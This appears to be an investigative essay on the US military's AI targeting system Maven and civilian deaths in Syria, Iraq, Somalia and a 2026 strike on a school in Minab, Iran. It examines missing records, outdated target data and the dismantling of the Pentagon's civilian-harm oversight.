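In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Most US surveillance was directed at the compound. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

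If Maven flagged the three men's vehicle, the detection was correct, and a test of the software would count it as a success, much as a test would count the face match that led soldiers to Mosab Abu Toha in Gaza. It was a person who concluded that the vehicle was a threat. But without the flag, the three men might have driven home unnoticed, so Maven may have contributed to the deaths without making a mistake.

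The missing records leave this open at almost every point:

- The video and its time stamps would show whether the vehicle Maven flagged was the one the helicopters hit.
- A copy of the screen would show whether the commander read "vehicle" or something that implied an enemy.
- His reasons would show what made the vehicle look dangerous: its speed, its direction or merely its distance from his troops.
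- The list of sources would show whether anyone looked at the video again before the helicopters fired.

A commander in the middle of a raid has to protect his soldiers and may have only moments to check an identification. That could excuse a short check, but it doesn't excuse a missing record, because software can save the video and what was on the screen without taking any of his time.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that the strike had harmed civilians. After the broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only when Manson's book came out, seven years after the strike. Anyone who investigated the case before then had no reason to ask for a model version or a score.

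### The student killed in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that month that the military had been "using computer vision to identify where there might be threats". One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away.

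The official account of the deaths changed. A report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of an Independent article. In July 2025 the Defense Department confirmed one death, that of an adult man. Its condolence letter to the family, dated 29 January 2025, did not mention how he died.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

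Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, including the more than 1,000 that the military released to The New York Times in 2022, and found that they have not examined the technology used to choose the target. If the investigation into al-Rawi's death was the same, nobody would have looked for AI, and finding no indication of it is weak evidence that none was used.

Whether AI was "used" in a strike may also have no yes-or-no answer. A model might have flagged a yard that analysts then watched for weeks while they built a case from other sources. A force can avoid the argument by logging every detection that anyone opened while preparing a target, so that investigators can decide how much each one mattered.

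An inquiry would first have to establish whether the car was the intended target. If it was not, a person or a machine misidentified it. If it was, the identification may have been sound, and the failure was that nobody saw the young man standing next to the car or that someone saw him and fired anyway. A better object detector might help prevent a misidentification, and a final check of live video might help prevent the other kind of failure.

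Not knowing which strikes relied on AI also makes it harder to prevent further mistakes. If engineers discover that one version of the model confuses water tanks with rocket launchers, a commander who has recorded the version number can pull every file that version processed and check the remaining targets the same day. By its own account, CENTCOM couldn't do that for the February 2024 strikes.

A partial remedy seems to exist already. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If targeting staff copied that disclosure and the product's number into the target file, the spokesperson's question would take minutes to answer.

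### Why the Somali figures can't convict the software

Airwars has counted alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny, summarising Shabibi's article, gives its figures for the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017:

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
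| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

Neither part can be attributed to Maven. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces there needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more.

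A hypothetical case shows the effect of such a change. Analysts are 80% sure that the man in a vehicle is a fighter, and a child may be in the back seat. Under the old rule the commander lets the vehicle go, but under a looser one he may attack it, even with the same image, analysts and software. Deaths per strike would therefore probably have risen even if Maven had never been deployed.

The timing also fits looser rules of engagement better than it fits Maven's software. Amnesty International counted 14 US strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, the Mail & Guardian reported. The number had therefore more than doubled before Maven could have had much effect. In its 2019 report, Amnesty blamed the loosened rules for mistakes and misidentification, according to The Intercept (2019). US Africa Command rejected all of Amnesty's findings.

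The operators had disconnected Maven for part of the "after" period. The first period had only 64 strikes, and one in seven of those is about nine, so chance alone could produce a gap like the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5.

Maven may still have caused some of the additional strikes, and some of the resulting deaths, because its purpose was to find more targets faster. Despite the headline, Shabibi is careful on this point and names the other factors. The article concludes more firmly that no evidence shows AI reducing harm or making targeting more accurate, as its advocates promised. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which suggests that nobody was measuring the effects very closely.

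To isolate Maven's effect, an investigator would compare strikes that began with one of its flags to strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. That requires the flag number in each strike file. Shabibi (2026) notes in the Airwars version of *Maven's dawn* that even the total number of AI-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria remains secret. With public data, an investigator could at most split the two years before December 2017 at the date the rules changed. If deaths per strike had already risen by that December, Maven can't have caused that part of the rise.

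### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

Other counts differ, partly because some include only pupils. Within days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had been killed, which Reuters could not confirm (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that Iranian officials later put the death toll at between 168 and 180, and quotes an Iranian-American journalist who objected that every number came from the regime. UN experts first reported at least 165 schoolgirls killed, and later UN communications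 cited at least 168 dead, including staff (*UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times).

In the newest official finding, from September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. The Defense Department declined to comment.

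The department has not published its findings. CENTCOM ordered an investigation in March, led by a general from outside the command. Officials involved in it told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The account of the causes below therefore comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously about the unpublished report.

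**The targeting data were out of date.** Years earlier, analysts had correctly identified the site as part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base. A commercial satellite picture from 2018 shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and markings for children's games. One US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting, which still listed the school as a military facility.

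**People then skipped the checks that could have caught this.** The administration ordered an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to finalise targets, and US forces hit more than 1,000 of them in 24 hours. None of CENTCOM's civilian-harm specialists reviewed the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut their team from ten people to one and partly because planners had decided not to involve it. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though not compulsory. Officials couldn't say whether one would have caught the mistake.

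Time was a weaker obstacle than it appears. Spending ten minutes examining a recent satellite picture of each of 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, which 28 analysts working six hours each could finish in one day. The strikes were planned, and the football pitch had been visible for eight years.

According to the officials, staff entered the site into Maven Smart System under its old label, along with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Their account differs from the common assumption that a computer-vision model misidentified a playground as a barracks. Preparing such lists used to take hours, and Maven did much of that work in minutes. Some CENTCOM staff also expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

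Palantir responds that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. That may well be right as a description of its contract. But the company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. An automatic check for old data was evidently possible, though nobody has said whether it would have flagged this site.

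Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* mentions reports that service members bypassed warnings about faulty targeting to speed up the strikes. If that happened, the failure is worse than misplaced trust, because someone had the right information and disregarded it. A log of each warning, who dismissed it and the reason they gave would show whether this happened.

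For a strike like this one, the age of the data matters more than the model version or the score. The most useful item on the reviewer's screen would have been the date someone last looked at the site, and an approval form could block approval if that date is more than a few months old.

### Were humans still central to targeting in Iran?

There is a good case that people were responsible for the strike. People had put the site into the database, and someone noticed the change in 2019. People also built two systems that did not exchange data, set the pace of the campaign, and left out the civilian-harm specialists. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Manson, who has reported on Maven for years, told Tech Policy Press that hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours "doesn't have to be because of AI". An old map is enough to cause a mistaken strike, and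 armies bombed schools by mistake long before they had software to rank targets.

This view is right about where the error began but less convincing about why nobody stopped it. If a planner believes that the platform has already checked for inconsistencies, he has a reason to check less carefully himself, and the lawyer who reviews the target after him may assume that both have checked. Six people can all be central to the decision and each approve the target while relying on a check that never took place, leaving the school's wrong label uncorrected.

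Blaming machines for the disaster would also direct money towards better models, when the cheaper fix is to connect the analyst's 2019 note to the database that planners use. Restoring the civilian-harm review would also be cheap.

### The Inspector General and the people who would have asked

The Pentagon had set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to ask such questions. It did so under the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which the Biden administration wrote after the Kabul strike of 2021 and which took effect in 2022. On 13 May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) published its evaluation of how well the department had carried out the plan.

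It found progress until early 2025, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reports. Then a senior policy official and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced no decision, but officials began shutting down parts of the programme anyway. Meetings stopped, staff left or moved to other jobs, and some funding ended. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), the Inspector General warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have.

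Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the department remained committed to reducing civilian harm and that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. According to The Intercept (2026), a former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security also reports concerns that the Inspector General's office may not be politically independent, because of the new inspector general's actions and past affiliation with the Trump administration. But it finds that many of the report's results agree with earlier research by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

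The staffing figures support the critics. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Truthout, relaying Turse, 2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and that the nine may not investigate the Minab strike. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that fewer than 20 people remained across the department's teams. If a reorganisation had moved the work elsewhere, more people would still be doing it.

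The Inspector General noted that the military had stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm. For tracing mistakes, that loss may matter more than the loss of staff, because the database would have been the natural place to record whether a strike began with an AI flag and which version produced it. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting its attacks on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That is few enough that a few clerks could fill in the table at the head of this section for every death, provided the units had kept the records.

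Service members now use Maven and another AI tool, AskSage, for some of the assessments of civilian surroundings that the specialists used to make. Software may do parts of this well, such as counting houses near a target. But if it draws on the same database as the target list, a school listed there as a barracks will get through both the target proposal and the check. The assessor should examine a new image of the site before looking at the old label.
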